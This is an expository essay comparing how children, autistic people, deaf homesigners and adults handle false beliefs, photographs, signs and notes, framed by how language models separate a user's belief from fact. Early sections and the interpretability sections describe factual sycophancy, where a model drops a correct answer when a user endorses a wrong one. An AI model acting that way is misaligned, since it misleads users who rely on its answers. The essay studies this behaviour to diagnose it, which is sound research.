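# How language models distinguish what an agent believes from what a document states

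## Beliefs, documents and the tests that compare them

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people think, want and intend, and to use this to predict what they will do. It includes distinguishing someone's false belief from the facts. Photographs, signs and documents pose a similar problem, because they too can fail to match how things are now. Since about 1990, psychologists have debated whether people handle all of these with one general capacity for understanding representations (anything that stands for a state of the world) or have a separate mechanism for beliefs. Researchers now ask a similar question about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models often abandon a correct answer when a user states a wrong one, and the right fix depends on whether the fault lies in how a model handles the user's beliefs or in how it handles claims from any source.

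One story can illustrate most of the distinctions. Ana leaves her keys in the kitchen drawer and goes for a walk. While she is out, her brother moves them to the bowl by the front door, so Ana still thinks they are in the drawer. In a false-belief test, the question is where Ana thinks the keys are or where she will look for them. In a false-photograph test, someone photographs the open drawer before the brother moves the keys, and the question is where the keys are in the photograph. In a false-sign test, an arrow marked KEYS still points at the drawer after the move. In the document version, a flatmate has left a note that reads "The keys are in the drawer". The brother moves the keys in every version, and the correct answer is always the drawer.

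That question is about where Ana thinks the keys are, where the photograph shows them, or what the note states. Where the keys really are is a separate question, and the answer is the bowl. A user might also give a language model the whole story, add "I think they are in the drawer", and ask where the keys are. The correct answer is still the bowl, but whether the model gives it depends on more than its ability to follow the story.

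### Reporting a view and adopting a claim

Reporting a view means saying correctly what a person believes or a document states, whether or not it is true. Adopting a claim means giving that person's or document's claim as one's own answer to a factual question. Suppose a user, Ana, thinks the keys are in the drawer when they are actually in the bowl. A model that answers "the drawer" both when asked where Ana thinks the keys are and when asked where they really are has reported her belief correctly but also adopted her mistake. If it answered "the bowl" to both questions, it would avoid her mistake but misreport her belief, as three-year-olds tend to do. A high score on false-belief tests is therefore poor evidence that a model will avoid adopting a user's mistake.

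Adopting a claim is often the sensible thing to do. If the prompt contains no story and the user simply mentions that the keys are in the drawer, the model has nothing better to go on. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use "in-context updating" for any revision of an answer in light of information in the prompt or conversation. They judge an update by the support available at the time, even if the new answer later turns out wrong. Factual sycophancy is the case where a model gives up an answer it would otherwise get right because the user endorses a wrong one or doubts the right one. (In their experiments the right answer comes from what the model learned in training, as with an exam question. In the story of the keys both the truth and the mistake are in the prompt, which makes it a slightly different test.)

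Even a clear case of adoption has two possible explanations, and the model's reply is the same word under both. The user's remark may have served as evidence about where the keys are, just as a note would. Or the model may agree because its training rewarded agreement. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model can agree with a user without having concluded that the user is right.

In false-belief tests too, a model's answer may not show how the model reached it. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) distinguishes whether a model gives the answers people give from whether it reaches them by the computation people use. The paper describes a robot programmed to lift its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors pick up a red dot. The robot passes the mirror test of self-recognition, but this is not evidence of self-knowledge. Shortcuts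 in language models can be less obvious. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model can predict that Anne will look in the kitchen merely because forks are usually kept there. The same concern applies to the story of Ana's keys, and an experimenter would want to run it again with the drawer and bowl exchanged. Wrong answers can also be misleading. In one altered story, a bag has a false label but is transparent, and a model that gets the character's belief wrong may have failed to connect transparent plastic with seeing what is inside. People also do worse on such altered stories.

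### Photographs, signs and documents

To find out whether beliefs are special, psychologists needed something that resembled a belief in every respect except being mental. Photographs, which seemed ideal, are a flawed comparison because they record a past moment. A picture of the keys in the drawer remains an accurate record of when it was taken, even if the keys have since been moved. Perner, Leekam and colleagues, in *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, an unpublished manuscript from the early 1990s, call such a photograph "not false but only outdated". Ana's belief is false because it is about the present. Iao and Leekam (2014), in *Non-Specificity and Theory of Mind*, use prepositions to mark this difference, describing the photograph as "of" a past situation and the belief as "about" the current one.

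This affects how hard the questions are. The photograph question involves no conflict, because "the keys were in the drawer then" and "the keys are in the bowl now" are both true. The belief question does, because Ana believes the keys are in the drawer now, when they are actually in the bowl.

Signs do not have this flaw. By public convention, an arrow marked KEYS indicates where the keys are now, so if the keys move and the arrow stays, the sign is false in the same way as Ana's belief. This can happen without anyone being mistaken. Iao and Leekam built an electric signpost that turned towards whichever of two boxes held a hidden object. The experimenter then unplugged it and swapped the boxes, so the sign pointed to the wrong one. Perner and Leekam (2008) argue in *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false* that the sign is the true structural match for a false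 belief.

There is also an objection to using signs. Cohen, Sasaki and German (2015), in *Specialized mechanisms for theory of mind*, observe that pictures and arrows are usually thought to be more or less accurate, whereas a belief, like a sentence, is true or false, though they grant that philosophers dispute this. If people have to turn a sign into something like a sentence before they can reason about it, a difference between signs and beliefs could come from that extra step. Cohen and colleagues therefore chose written notes. A note states a proposition, such as "the keys are in the drawer", which is the same kind of thing Ana believes.

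A note also has an author with beliefs, and the flatmate's beliefs about the keys almost entirely determine what the note states, barring lies and slips of the pen. A photographer's beliefs don't affect what a photograph shows. A person who cannot see the note might therefore infer its content by first working out what the flatmate believed. The experiment would then be comparing inferring a belief with inferring a belief and using it to work out what the note states.

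Cohen and colleagues showed participants videos in which a woman put a friend's purse in a drawer and wrote a note about where it was. An officemate then moved the purse or left it in place, and participants judged a statement about what the woman thought or about what the note showed. Both conditions used the same footage, so only the test statement differed. In later experiments, the woman also phoned her friend with the location, and the belief statements were about what the friend thought. The note and the friend's belief now both derived from what the woman thought, so any extra step in reasoning should have been the same for both.

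For these reasons, a result on photographs may not carry over to documents. Suppose part of a language model matters for questions about Ana's belief but not for questions about the photograph. That part could be specific to minds, but it could equally be specific to errors about the present, or to sentences as opposed to pictures. A false note shares both of these last two features with a false belief, so the same part might also matter for questions about the note.

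In the purse videos, nobody sees the words on the note, just as nobody sees a belief. Text prompts often include the note's words in full, so a model can answer by copying them, but it has to infer Ana's belief from the order of events. When a user types "I think they are in the drawer", the belief is also written out, which makes it much more like a note than Ana's unspoken belief is.

### What would show a separate mechanism

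When questions about beliefs and notes are well matched, the usual evidence for a separate mechanism is a dissociation, in which one ability is impaired or changed while a comparable one is not. *Domain-specificity and theory of mind* (Apperly, Samson and Humphreys, 2005) describes what to expect in people with brain injuries. If belief reasoning has its own process, some injuries should lower scores on belief tasks but not on matched tasks that involve no beliefs, and damage to general abilities such as language need not impair belief reasoning. The same logic applies to a language model when researchers switch off parts of it. The scores below are invented.

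| Invented scores (% correct) | Where does Ana think the keys are? | Where does the note state the keys are? |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 96 | 97 |
| Component set A switched off | 58 | 95 |
| Component set B switched off | 94 | 61 |

Taken alone, the row for set A is a single dissociation. It might reflect a belief mechanism, but unequal difficulty can produce the same row. For example, one process might serve both kinds of question, with belief questions needing 80 percent of its full strength and note questions only 40 percent. Damage that reduces the process to 60 percent would then ruin the belief answers and leave the note answers unchanged. The intact model's scores would not reveal the difference in difficulty, because the undamaged process is strong enough for both.

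Real tasks differ in difficulty for reasons that have little to do with beliefs. In the standard story, the participant knows where the keys are and has to keep that knowledge from influencing the answer. Apperly and colleagues describe a patient, WBA, who scored no better than chance on false-belief questions when he knew the object's true location, and above chance when he did not. He seems to have had trouble setting aside his own perspective. A photograph test may require less of this effort. Iao and Leekam cite evidence that children's scores on a self-control task correlate with their scores on belief and sign tests, but not on photograph tests. In *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients*, Apperly, Samson and colleagues gave eleven patients belief and photograph tests in which the patients did not know the true location. The two sets of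 results were strikingly similar.

Set B rules out difficulty as the explanation. If belief questions simply needed more of a shared process, damaging that process could not break the note questions and spare the belief questions. Sets A and B together make a double dissociation, but this doesn't establish what each set does. Set A might handle the verb "thinks", and set B might handle words inside quotation marks, in which case neither would be a mechanism for beliefs or for documents. Perner and colleagues found a crossed pattern in young children without any injury. Looking at the back of the photograph helped the children with photographs but not with beliefs, while a question beginning "In Mary's head" hurt their belief answers and had no similar effect on their photograph answers. A convincing case therefore needs both a double dissociation and tests with several wordings.

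A correlation between scores on belief tests and sign tests is only weak evidence that they measure a common ability. Cohen and colleagues give the example of shoe size and mathematical ability, which might be correlated among preschoolers for reasons unrelated to any common ability. Belief tests and sign tests both require following a plot, holding information in memory and ignoring a known location, and any of these shared demands could explain the correlation.

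### Parts of a language model and ways to test them

When a language model's weights (the numbers learned in training) are public, researchers can choose how to damage the model, undo the damage, and ask the same questions again. Neuropsychologists, by contrast, have to study the injuries that patients already have.

A model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each. A stack of layers revises these numbers one layer at a time. The running internal state at each token has the name residual stream, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe it as a shared memory to which each block adds its output. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the state *x* at layer *l* turns into the state at the next layer like this:

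$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}) + \text{feedforward}\big(x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l})\big)$$

The feed-forward part works on each token separately. Attention moves information between tokens through many small components called attention heads. Each head computes how relevant the earlier tokens are to the current one and copies more information from the more relevant ones. In the story of the keys, a head might carry "drawer" from the user's remark to the last token of the prompt. The model then converts the final state at that token into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

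Some methods only observe these states. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from them, such as whether Ana thinks the keys are in the drawer or in the bowl. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) gives the standard reading of a linear probe, the simplest kind: high accuracy means that the information is linearly accessible in the state. This is a correlation and doesn't show that the model uses the information, because a representation can predict a behaviour without helping to produce it. For this reason, Shapira and colleagues treat similar representations as only a preliminary check.

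Activation patching can show whether part of a model's activity causes its output to change. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting that activity during one run with activity saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". In this example, replacing one internal state with the state from the same layer at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower is enough to change the answer to "Paris".

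For the keys, one prompt would hold the story and the question, and the other would add "I think they are in the drawer". Say the model answers "bowl" to the plain prompt and "drawer" to the one with the opinion. The researcher copies a single head's output from the plain run into the opinion run and sees how far the answer moves back. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, who add lines such as "I believe the answer is (B)" to exam questions, express the movement as a fraction:

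$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

Here Δ is the logit of the model's original answer minus the logit of the answer the user prefers. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original answer. To use invented numbers again, if Δ were 4 in the plain run, −2 in the opinion run and 1 after patching, recovery would be 3/6, or one half. The result is causal because the researcher changed one thing and the answer changed. But the effect could reflect any difference between the two prompts, and the opinion prompt is also longer and mentions the drawer one extra time. To learn whether a head responds specifically to the user's belief, a researcher would have to compare the user's remark with the same claim in a note.

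Ablation is also causal. The researcher switches off a component and measures what the model can no longer do, which tests whether the model needs that component. Pruning does this to single weights. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) contrasts ablation with inspecting which words a head attends to, which is mainly observational. A null result is hard to interpret because other components can sometimes compensate. A large drop can also mislead if the damage has made the model worse at everything, so Shapira and colleagues check scores on standard benchmarks before they interpret a loss. Sets A and B in the invented table would come from finding the heads that matter for Ana's belief, switching them off, and then asking the model about the note.

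## Children's understanding of false beliefs, photographs and signs

Wimmer and Perner introduced the false-belief test in 1983, in much the same form as the story of Ana's keys. Three-year-olds usually name the place where the object is now, while children aged four and over usually name the place where the character left it (reviewed in Iao, 2010, *Children's Understanding of False Representations*). In 2001, Wellman, Cross and Watson combined many such experiments from different countries and found that children go from below chance to above chance between the ages of two and a half and five.

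Three-year-olds do worse than if they guessed between the two hiding places, because they keep answering with the object's real location. They have the same trouble with their own past beliefs. In a version with a Smarties box, the child expects sweets, finds a pencil, and is then asked what they thought was in the box before it was opened. Young children tend to answer "a pencil".

In 1990 Zaitchik adapted the false-belief story to ask about a photograph instead of a belief. Bert takes a Polaroid photograph of Duckie on a bed, and Duckie then moves to a bathtub. The child, who has not seen the front of the photograph, is asked, "In the picture, where is Duckie?" Most three-year-olds said the bathtub, while four- and five-year-olds said the bed. Zaitchik argued that the younger children knew how cameras work, could work out what the photograph would show and remembered where Duckie had been,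 so a failure to do any of these could not explain the mistake. Perner and colleagues later replicated the result with matched versions of the photograph and false-belief tests.

Children's scores on photograph tests generally don't correlate with their scores on belief tests. This matters because children find photographs as hard as beliefs at three and as easy at five, which seemed to count against a separate mechanism for beliefs. The simplest explanation of that pattern is that children learn something about representations in general at around four. But two abilities can appear at the same age for unrelated reasons, so a better check is whether the same children pass both tests. Iao lists five studies from 1992 to 1998 that found no correlation between the two scores. Leekam and Perner found one in 1991 but did not report whether it held after controlling for age or intelligence, and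 weak correlations in two later studies disappeared when the researchers controlled for age.

### Autistic children and Leslie's mechanism

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith reported in 1985 that autistic children often fail the false-belief test at ages when other children pass it. Leekam and Perner (1991) and Leslie and Thaiss (1992) then gave autistic children photograph tests as well, and the children passed these while failing the belief tests. According to Leslie and Thaiss's abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry reproduces, the children did very poorly on beliefs but scored at or near the maximum on comparable tests of pictures.

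Typical children could not have shown this single dissociation, because they start to pass both tests at about the same age. The dissociation also seems to rule out several mundane explanations. Both tests require a child to follow a story, remember where the object was and resist naming where it is now. Autistic children could evidently do all of this when the question was about a photograph, so the belief itself was the likely source of their difficulty.

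Leslie concluded that people have a dedicated mechanism for understanding mental states and that autism impairs it. Leslie (2000) calls it ToMM, for "theory of mind mechanism", and describes it as using a special kind of representation with four parts: the person, the person's attitude (such as believing or pretending), the thing in the world the attitude is about, and the attitude's content. In Leslie's example, a mother believes of a banana that "it is a telephone". A photograph has content but no attitude, so a child could understand photographs without this mechanism.

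Typical three-year-olds fail the test, which is a difficulty for this account because they should have the mechanism too if it is inborn. The usual answer, as Iao sets it out, is that they have the concept of belief but lack other skills the test requires, such as language and executive function (self-control, working memory and similar abilities). Perner and Wellman hold instead that children revise a theory. Young children assume that what people see and believe simply reflects reality, meet more and more cases where this is wrong, and at around four come to understand that a representation can be mistaken. On Leslie's account, the mechanism matures on its own timetable and does not require experience, whereas Perner holds that experience drives the change. Later evidence from attempts to train children and from people who grew up without a language is therefore especially relevant.

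### From photographs to signs

Perner and Leekam replied in 2008 that Leslie had drawn the conclusion from an unfair comparison, because a false belief is comparable to a misleading sign, not to an outdated photograph. Iao explains how a child could pass the photograph test but fail the belief test. The photograph test only requires the child to understand that a photograph shows whatever was in front of the camera, while the belief test requires the child to distinguish where the object is from where the character thinks it is. An autistic child might be able to do the first but not the second, for reasons unrelated to beliefs being mental.

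This reply makes it harder to explain why three-year-olds fail Zaitchik's test. If photographs require only an understanding of matching, and three-year-olds already have that understanding, they should pass. Iao suggests that they match the photograph to the present scene instead of the earlier one. This is plausible, but it means that three-year-olds make the same mistake on the two tests for different reasons.

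Parkin devised the standard false-sign test for a thesis in 1994 and wrote it up with Perner in 1996. In one story, an ice-cream van is parked behind a house, and a signpost correctly points down the road to it. The driver then moves the van to a church on a different road but forgets to change the sign. The child has to say where the sign shows the van is. Parkin found robust correlations between children's answers about signs and their answers about beliefs.

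Later studies added photographs to the comparison. Sabbagh, Moses and Shiverick (2006) found that, with age controlled, belief scores had a marginally significant correlation with sign scores and no significant correlation with photograph scores. The difference was clearer in Leekam and colleagues (2008). Children did about equally well on beliefs and signs, and belief scores correlated significantly more strongly with sign scores than with photograph scores, even with age and the remaining test controlled. Perner and Leekam reviewed studies in which correlations between beliefs and signs ranged from 0.50 to 0.88, and they also cite brain imaging in support.

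In Iao's first experiment, 28 children answered three questions about beliefs and three about labels. The 14 younger ones, aged from 3 years 4 months to 4 years 5 months, averaged 0.57 correct on beliefs and 0.64 on labels. The 14 older ones, who were up to 5 years 2 months old, averaged 2.21 and 2.36. The correlation between the two scores was 0.66, with no control for age. Both scores rise steeply with age, so age must account for some of that correlation.

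### Training children on one test and testing them on the other

A training experiment is better evidence than a correlation because the experimenter decides which children get which experience. Slaughter (1998) trained children on beliefs or photographs and found that training on one did not help with the other. *Further Evidence for Nonspecificity of Theory of Mind in Preschoolers* (Iao, Leekam and colleagues, 2011) used Slaughter's design with signs instead of photographs.

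In Iao's thesis, the experimenter screened 166 children and selected those who could remember what had been in a doll's house but failed both questions about a false belief. Fifty-seven of these children, aged between 3 and 5, completed the experiment in three groups of 19. Each group practised one task in two sessions about a week apart. After someone had moved some sweets or bananas, one group said where an arrow showed they were, and another said where a character called Maxi thought they were. A control group judged whether a row of blocks contained more blocks after the experimenter had spread it out. The experimenter told the children whether each answer was right.

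The final test, about a week later, used new materials: a drink bottle with a toothbrush or paintbrush in it, and a plaster or crayon box with something unexpected inside. The children had to say what contents the bottle's label showed, what they had first thought was in the box, and what Charlie, a doll asleep under the table, would think was in it. None of these answers was a location, so a child could not succeed by repeating "the place where it was before".

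| Training (19 children each) | What does the label show? | What did you think? | What will Charlie think? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | 10 correct | 9 correct | 5 correct |
| Beliefs | 12 correct | 5 correct | 11 correct |
| Number (control) | 3 correct | 4 correct | 3 correct |

Training children on beliefs helped them understand signs. Of the children who had practised on Maxi's beliefs, 63 percent got the bottle label right, compared with 16 percent of the control group, and they did at least as well as children who had practised on signs. This result is hard to reconcile with Leslie's view that children understand beliefs through a mechanism reserved for minds, because exercising that mechanism should not change their understanding of labels.

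There is much less evidence of transfer in the opposite direction. Sign training barely changed the answers about Charlie (5 correct against 3). Iao and colleagues report that it contributed to children's understanding of their own false beliefs (9 correct against 4), but the three groups did not differ reliably on that question. The paper's description of the two tests as "potentially transferable" seems about right.

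One explanation is that 19 children per group are too few to detect a moderate effect. Another is that children understand a label partly by thinking about the person who put it there to inform others. Practice with beliefs would then help with labels, while practice with arrows need not help with beliefs. In that case, understanding beliefs could still involve something specific to minds. Belief training may instead have simply taught the children that the experimenter was not asking what was really there, but sign training should have taught the same lesson, and it did not help with Charlie. The contrast with Slaughter's photographs is also uncertain, because Slaughter's groups were only about half the size and the experiment could easily have missed a transfer effect.

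### Signs and autistic children

If autistic children have difficulty with beliefs in particular, they should pass sign tests as they pass photograph tests. Bowler, Briskman and colleagues reported the first relevant result in 2005. Children had to predict where a driverless train would go to collect cargo from planes, guided by a signal that was sometimes wrong. Leekam (2016) notes in *Social cognitive impairment and autism* that ten-year-old autistic children did as badly on this task as on false-belief tasks. Scores on the two tasks correlated strongly in autistic children and in the comparison groups.

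However, the wording of the questions could explain this whole pattern. "Where does she think the keys are?" and "Where does the sign show the keys are?" both contain one clause inside another, while "Where are the keys in the picture?" does not. A child who struggled with nested clauses would do badly on beliefs and signs and well on photographs, regardless of what the child understood about any of them.

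Iao and Leekam built their electric signpost for this reason. Their video tests need almost no language, and the child never knows where the object is, so the child has no known location to set aside. In the belief version, a woman sees which box the object goes into, a man swaps the boxes while she is out, and she returns and briefly marks the box she thinks holds the object. In the photograph version, the child sees a photograph of the inside of the boxes taken before the swap. In the signpost version, the clue is the direction the unplugged arrow still points. In all three versions, the child has to choose the box that the clue does not indicate.

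The first participants were 40 typical children. The 20 younger ones, between about three and a half and five years old, scored below chance on beliefs, photographs and signs, and the 20 older ones, aged five and six, scored above chance on all three. With verbal ability and the remaining test controlled, the correlation between beliefs and signs was 0.52 and the one between beliefs and photographs was a non-significant 0.26. So the connection between beliefs and signs does not depend on complicated questions. But scores on signs also correlated significantly with scores on photographs, at 0.34, so they were not related only to scores on beliefs. On control trials that required memory but no understanding of representations, the younger children were at chance in the belief and sign versions and above chance in the photograph version, so a heavier memory load may be part of what the belief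 and sign tests have in common.

In their last experiment, Iao and Leekam compared 18 autistic children, with an average age of 8 years 9 months, with 18 typical children who were about two and a half years younger but similar in vocabulary and non-verbal intelligence. The typical children scored above chance on every task, but the autistic children did so only on photographs. The autistic children scored significantly lower than the typical children on beliefs and signs, by about one standard deviation on each, but the difference on photographs was not significant.

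The gap between the groups was significant on signs but not on photographs, as Perner and Leekam's reply predicts. This doesn't establish that the two gaps differ, and the test for whether the gap depended on the kind of representation was not significant (p = 0.10). Leekam's 2016 review also likens the autistic children to typical three- to five-year-olds, but those younger children scored reliably below chance, which means that they had a consistent wrong answer. The autistic children's average was near chance, which could come from some of them understanding the tests and others not, and as a group they improved over the three sessions. Leslie's account requires a difficulty confined to beliefs, and the experiment shows no sign of one.

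### Deaf adults without a conventional language

Deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign, and who therefore learn an accessible language late, show the same pattern as people with autism of passing photograph tests and failing belief tests. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, studied a more extreme case, four homesigners in Nicaragua aged 26 to 35. Homesigners are deaf people who have acquired neither a spoken nor a sign language and who communicate with their families through gestures they have created themselves. The four participants had almost no schooling, but they had ordinary social lives and showed no sign of the social difficulties found in autism.

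One comparison group was six people from the first cohort to use Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children began to create among themselves when a special school in Managua expanded in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The other was eight hearing adults who were native Spanish speakers with little or no schooling.

In the photograph test, the experimenter took an instant picture of a toy duck on a chair, laid the print face down while it developed, and replaced the duck with a truck. Everyone who took the test, including all four homesigners, indicated that the picture would show the duck.

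The belief test relied on experience and used very little language. Each participant first fell for two tricks. One used plates of one, two and four cookies, but the four cookies were ceramic fakes. The other used a matchbox that looked right for lighting a candle or cigarette but contained a key. A newcomer then faced the same choices, and the participant earned a small sum each time they correctly predicted what the newcomer would do.

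| Passed | Photograph | Cookies | Matchbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First-cohort signers | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Spanish speakers with little schooling | 7 of 7 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners' mistakes were systematic. They predicted that the newcomer would prefer the two real cookies, never the single one, and would match the matchbox with the lock. Forgetfulness can't explain these mistakes, because someone who had forgotten the tricks would have gone by appearances and answered correctly. The homesigners also correctly predicted what the newcomer would do after discovering each trick.

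Gagne and Coppola conclude that a lifetime of watching people is enough to understand photographs but not false beliefs, which seem to require a shared language. The homesigners had no inborn social impairment, yet they passed the photograph test and failed the false-belief test. That pattern alone is therefore not good evidence that autism involves damage to an inborn mechanism. The pattern also does not fit easily with a mechanism that matures by itself, because the homesigners had had around thirty years for it to mature. A defender of Leslie could reply that the homesigners have the mechanism but lack the skills to show it in an explicit test. Gagne and Coppola allow for something like this and suggest measuring where homesigners look while they watch a character with a false belief.

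Four people is a very small sample, and the photograph test had only one critical question, while the belief test was long and involved another person. Knowing a language is also clearly not enough to pass the belief tests. Half of the Spanish speakers failed the cookie task and more than half failed the matchbox task, despite having spoken Spanish all their lives. Five of the six signers had taken the same belief test about ten years earlier and had not improved. Schooling may matter, and so may how often people talk about what others think. Gagne and Coppola also mention that deaf people may credit a hearing experimenter with too much knowledge, because they are used to people who can hear knowing things that they don't.

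### Is it autism or language?

The argument from autism also depends on the original finding being sound, which Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019) dispute in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*. They list other groups who also fail false-belief tests, including children with specific language impairment (difficulty with language that is not part of a wider condition), Down syndrome, cerebral palsy and epilepsy, as well as deaf and blind children. Typical children are more likely to fail if they have fewer siblings, and many autistic people pass. The 1985 study had only 20 autistic participants, and Gernsbacher and Yergeau quote six later studies that did not find the group difference it reported.

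They think language best explains the average difference in false-belief scores between autistic and non-autistic participants. In the studies they review, comprehension of spoken language predicts nearly half of the variation in scores, and vocabulary can predict nearly three quarters. When researchers compare the two groups, vocabulary can predict the scores better than the diagnosis does. Autism by definition involves difficulty with communication, so an average difference on a test made of stories and questions is not surprising.

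How much of the difference comes from the words of the test is disputed, since removing them doesn't always remove the difference. Colle, Baron-Cohen and Hill (2007), in *Do children with autism have a theory of mind?*, used a non-verbal belief test and reported a specific difficulty in autistic children with little language, compared with children who had specific language impairment. The autistic children in Iao and Leekam's study also struggled with a test that had hardly any words. However, children who take a non-verbal test still differ in how much language they have to think with. Meristo, Surian and Strid (2024), in *False belief understanding in deaf children*, found that children with cochlear implants scored above chance when the story and question were verbal, but not on two non-verbal versions, which suggests that words help some children.

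### What photographs and signs each support

Some people can say what an old photograph shows but not what a mistaken person believes. This is true of autistic children, deaf children with late access to language and adult homesigners, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample. Belief tests must therefore require something that photograph tests do not. That could equally be an understanding of minds, an understanding of misrepresentation, a command of certain sentences or a better memory, and experiments with photographs alone cannot decide between these.

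The results on signs favour Perner's account. Children begin to pass sign and belief tests at about the same age, their scores on the two are correlated after controlling for photograph scores, and practice on beliefs improves their answers about labels. If children had a mechanism for minds alone, we would expect some group to pass on signs and fail on beliefs, but no group in these studies did. Still, much of this evidence is a failure to find differences in groups of 14 to 20 children, and groups of that size could hide a smaller contribution specific to beliefs. Gagne and Coppola did not ask the homesigners about a misleading sign. The homesigners' answers would have been informative because they are the clearest case of people who understand photographs but not false beliefs.

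## Adults' brains and reaction times on beliefs and public representations

Most adults with some schooling can answer questions about false beliefs, photographs and signs, so their scores do little to distinguish these abilities. Researchers have instead recorded adults' brain activity, timed their answers and tested people with brain injuries. Some results favour a separate mechanism for beliefs more clearly than any results from children do, but others do not fit one.

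### Belief stories and photograph stories in a scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity in each part of the brain. To find the parts that respond to beliefs, researchers use a localizer, in which they present two matched sets of stories and look for areas that are more active during one set than the other. The standard localizer comes from *People thinking about thinking people* (2003), for which Saxe and Kanwisher wrote twelve stories about false beliefs and twelve about photographs.

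In one belief story, Emily knows nothing about cars and believes John when he tells her that his Ford is a Porsche. The participant then chooses a word to complete "When Emily sees John's car she thinks it is a". In one photograph story, someone photographs an apple "hanging on a tree branch", and then the wind blows the apple to the ground. The participant has to say where the developed photograph shows the apple. Half of the questions in each set were about the real situation, so participants could not prepare one kind of answer.

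Saxe and Kanwisher scanned the whole brains of 21 adults. Belief stories produced more activity than photograph stories in both temporo-parietal junctions (TPJ), the areas above and behind the ears where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. The difference also appeared in the precuneus (on the inner surface towards the back of the brain), part of the right temporal lobe and the medial frontal cortex (behind the middle of the forehead).

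Participants took slightly longer over the photograph questions (2.8 seconds against 2.6), so the belief stories were probably not harder. The TPJ might instead respond to any story with a person in it, so fourteen participants also read descriptions of people's looks, such as one about a girl who was always the tallest in her class. These produced no more activity in the TPJ than descriptions of planets and other objects, but stories about what people wanted produced more. A desire, such as wanting a picnic in the park, is not a false representation, so the TPJ does not respond only to false representations.

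An average over twelve stories could still depend on one or two unusual ones. Dodell-Feder, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2011), in *fMRI item analysis in a theory of mind task*, tested 62 adults on what is now the standard set of 20 stories about beliefs and 20 about photographs and maps. They chose the regions using 32 of the participants and measured the response to each story in the other 30. They also treated both the stories and the participants as samples from larger populations. The belief stories still produced more activity, by 6.1 standard errors in the right TPJ and 4.9 in the left.

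Dodell-Feder and colleagues then scored every story on 19 features, including its length, its grammar and how easy it was to picture. None of these improved their predictions of the TPJ's response once they knew whether the story was about a belief. In the precuneus, the best predictor was the number of people in the story. Belief stories also tended to have more people, however, so the two effects are hard to separate.

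The averages hide some overlap between the sets, as the highest and lowest responses in the right TPJ show.

| Story | Type | Response in right TPJ |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah's sister borrows her shoes and puts them back somewhere else | Belief (highest) | 0.446 |
| Jeff, who is colour-blind, puts on a pink shirt instead of a white one | Belief (lowest) | −0.059 |
| A traffic camera photographs a black car, which someone then paints red | Photograph (highest) | 0.241 |
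| A museum displays old maps of islands that have since eroded | Map (lowest) | −0.470 |

The traffic-camera story produced more activity than the story about Jeff, although only Jeff has a false belief. Responses to individual stories correlated at about 0.8 between random halves of the participants, so differences like this are not just noise. Dodell-Feder and colleagues could not explain them. One guess is that readers start to wonder about the driver's motives when a car speeds through a stoplight and soon afterwards has a new colour and new number plates.

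The basic finding has held up well. The meta-analysis *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* drew on 15 studies that compared belief stories with photograph stories. The result does not depend on photographs. *The impact of incidental anxiety on the neural signature of mentalizing* compared stories about beliefs with stories about outcomes, and the difference reached 6.6 standard errors in the left TPJ and 6.4 in the right.

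### Left and right differ on false signs

A photograph is outdated where a belief is false, so the localizer has the same weakness as Zaitchik's test for children. Perner and colleagues in 2006 and Aichhorn and colleagues in 2009 therefore added stories about false signs. Arora, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*, describe both studies. (Perner and Aichhorn are among the co-authors.)

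The stories are closely matched. In the belief version, Julia sees an ice-cream van heading for the lake but does not see it turn off to the town hall. In the photograph version, she takes a picture of the van by a pond before it moves to the market place. In the sign version, the van goes to the town hall while the vendor's sign still points to the lake. The researchers compared brain responses to the three versions in the regions that respond more to beliefs than to photographs. Both studies found the same pattern in and around the TPJ.

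| Comparison | Right side | Left side |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and signs | More activity for beliefs | No difference |
| Signs and photographs | No difference | More activity for signs |

The region on the left responds similarly to signs and beliefs, and children's scores on the two are also similar. Arora and colleagues think this region tracks differences in perspective, meaning two ways of representing the same thing, whether or not one of them is in somebody's mind. Julia's belief and the sign both conflict with what the reader knows about the van, whereas the photograph does not.

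Arora and colleagues tested this idea with sentences that involve neither a mistake nor a sign. Participants first learned that on a bus trip the tour guide talks to the passengers as much as the driver, which suggests two people, and then that "the tour guide is also the driver". The left region was more active when participants realised that both descriptions applied to one person than when they read a control sentence. The researchers also combined 25 studies of false beliefs, 14 of visual perspective and 16 of memory for personal experiences, and found that all three kinds of task activated a common area on the left. However, they used a lenient criterion, counting a new task as support if its activity overlapped with the area for any one of the three kinds of task. Neighbouring groups of neurons in such a broad region could also have different functions.

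The right-hemisphere result is the best imaging evidence for a mechanism used only for thinking about minds. The sign misrepresents the present, as Julia's belief does, but it produced no more activity there than a photograph. A written note might produce a different result, because it states a proposition and has an author whose beliefs a reader can think about.

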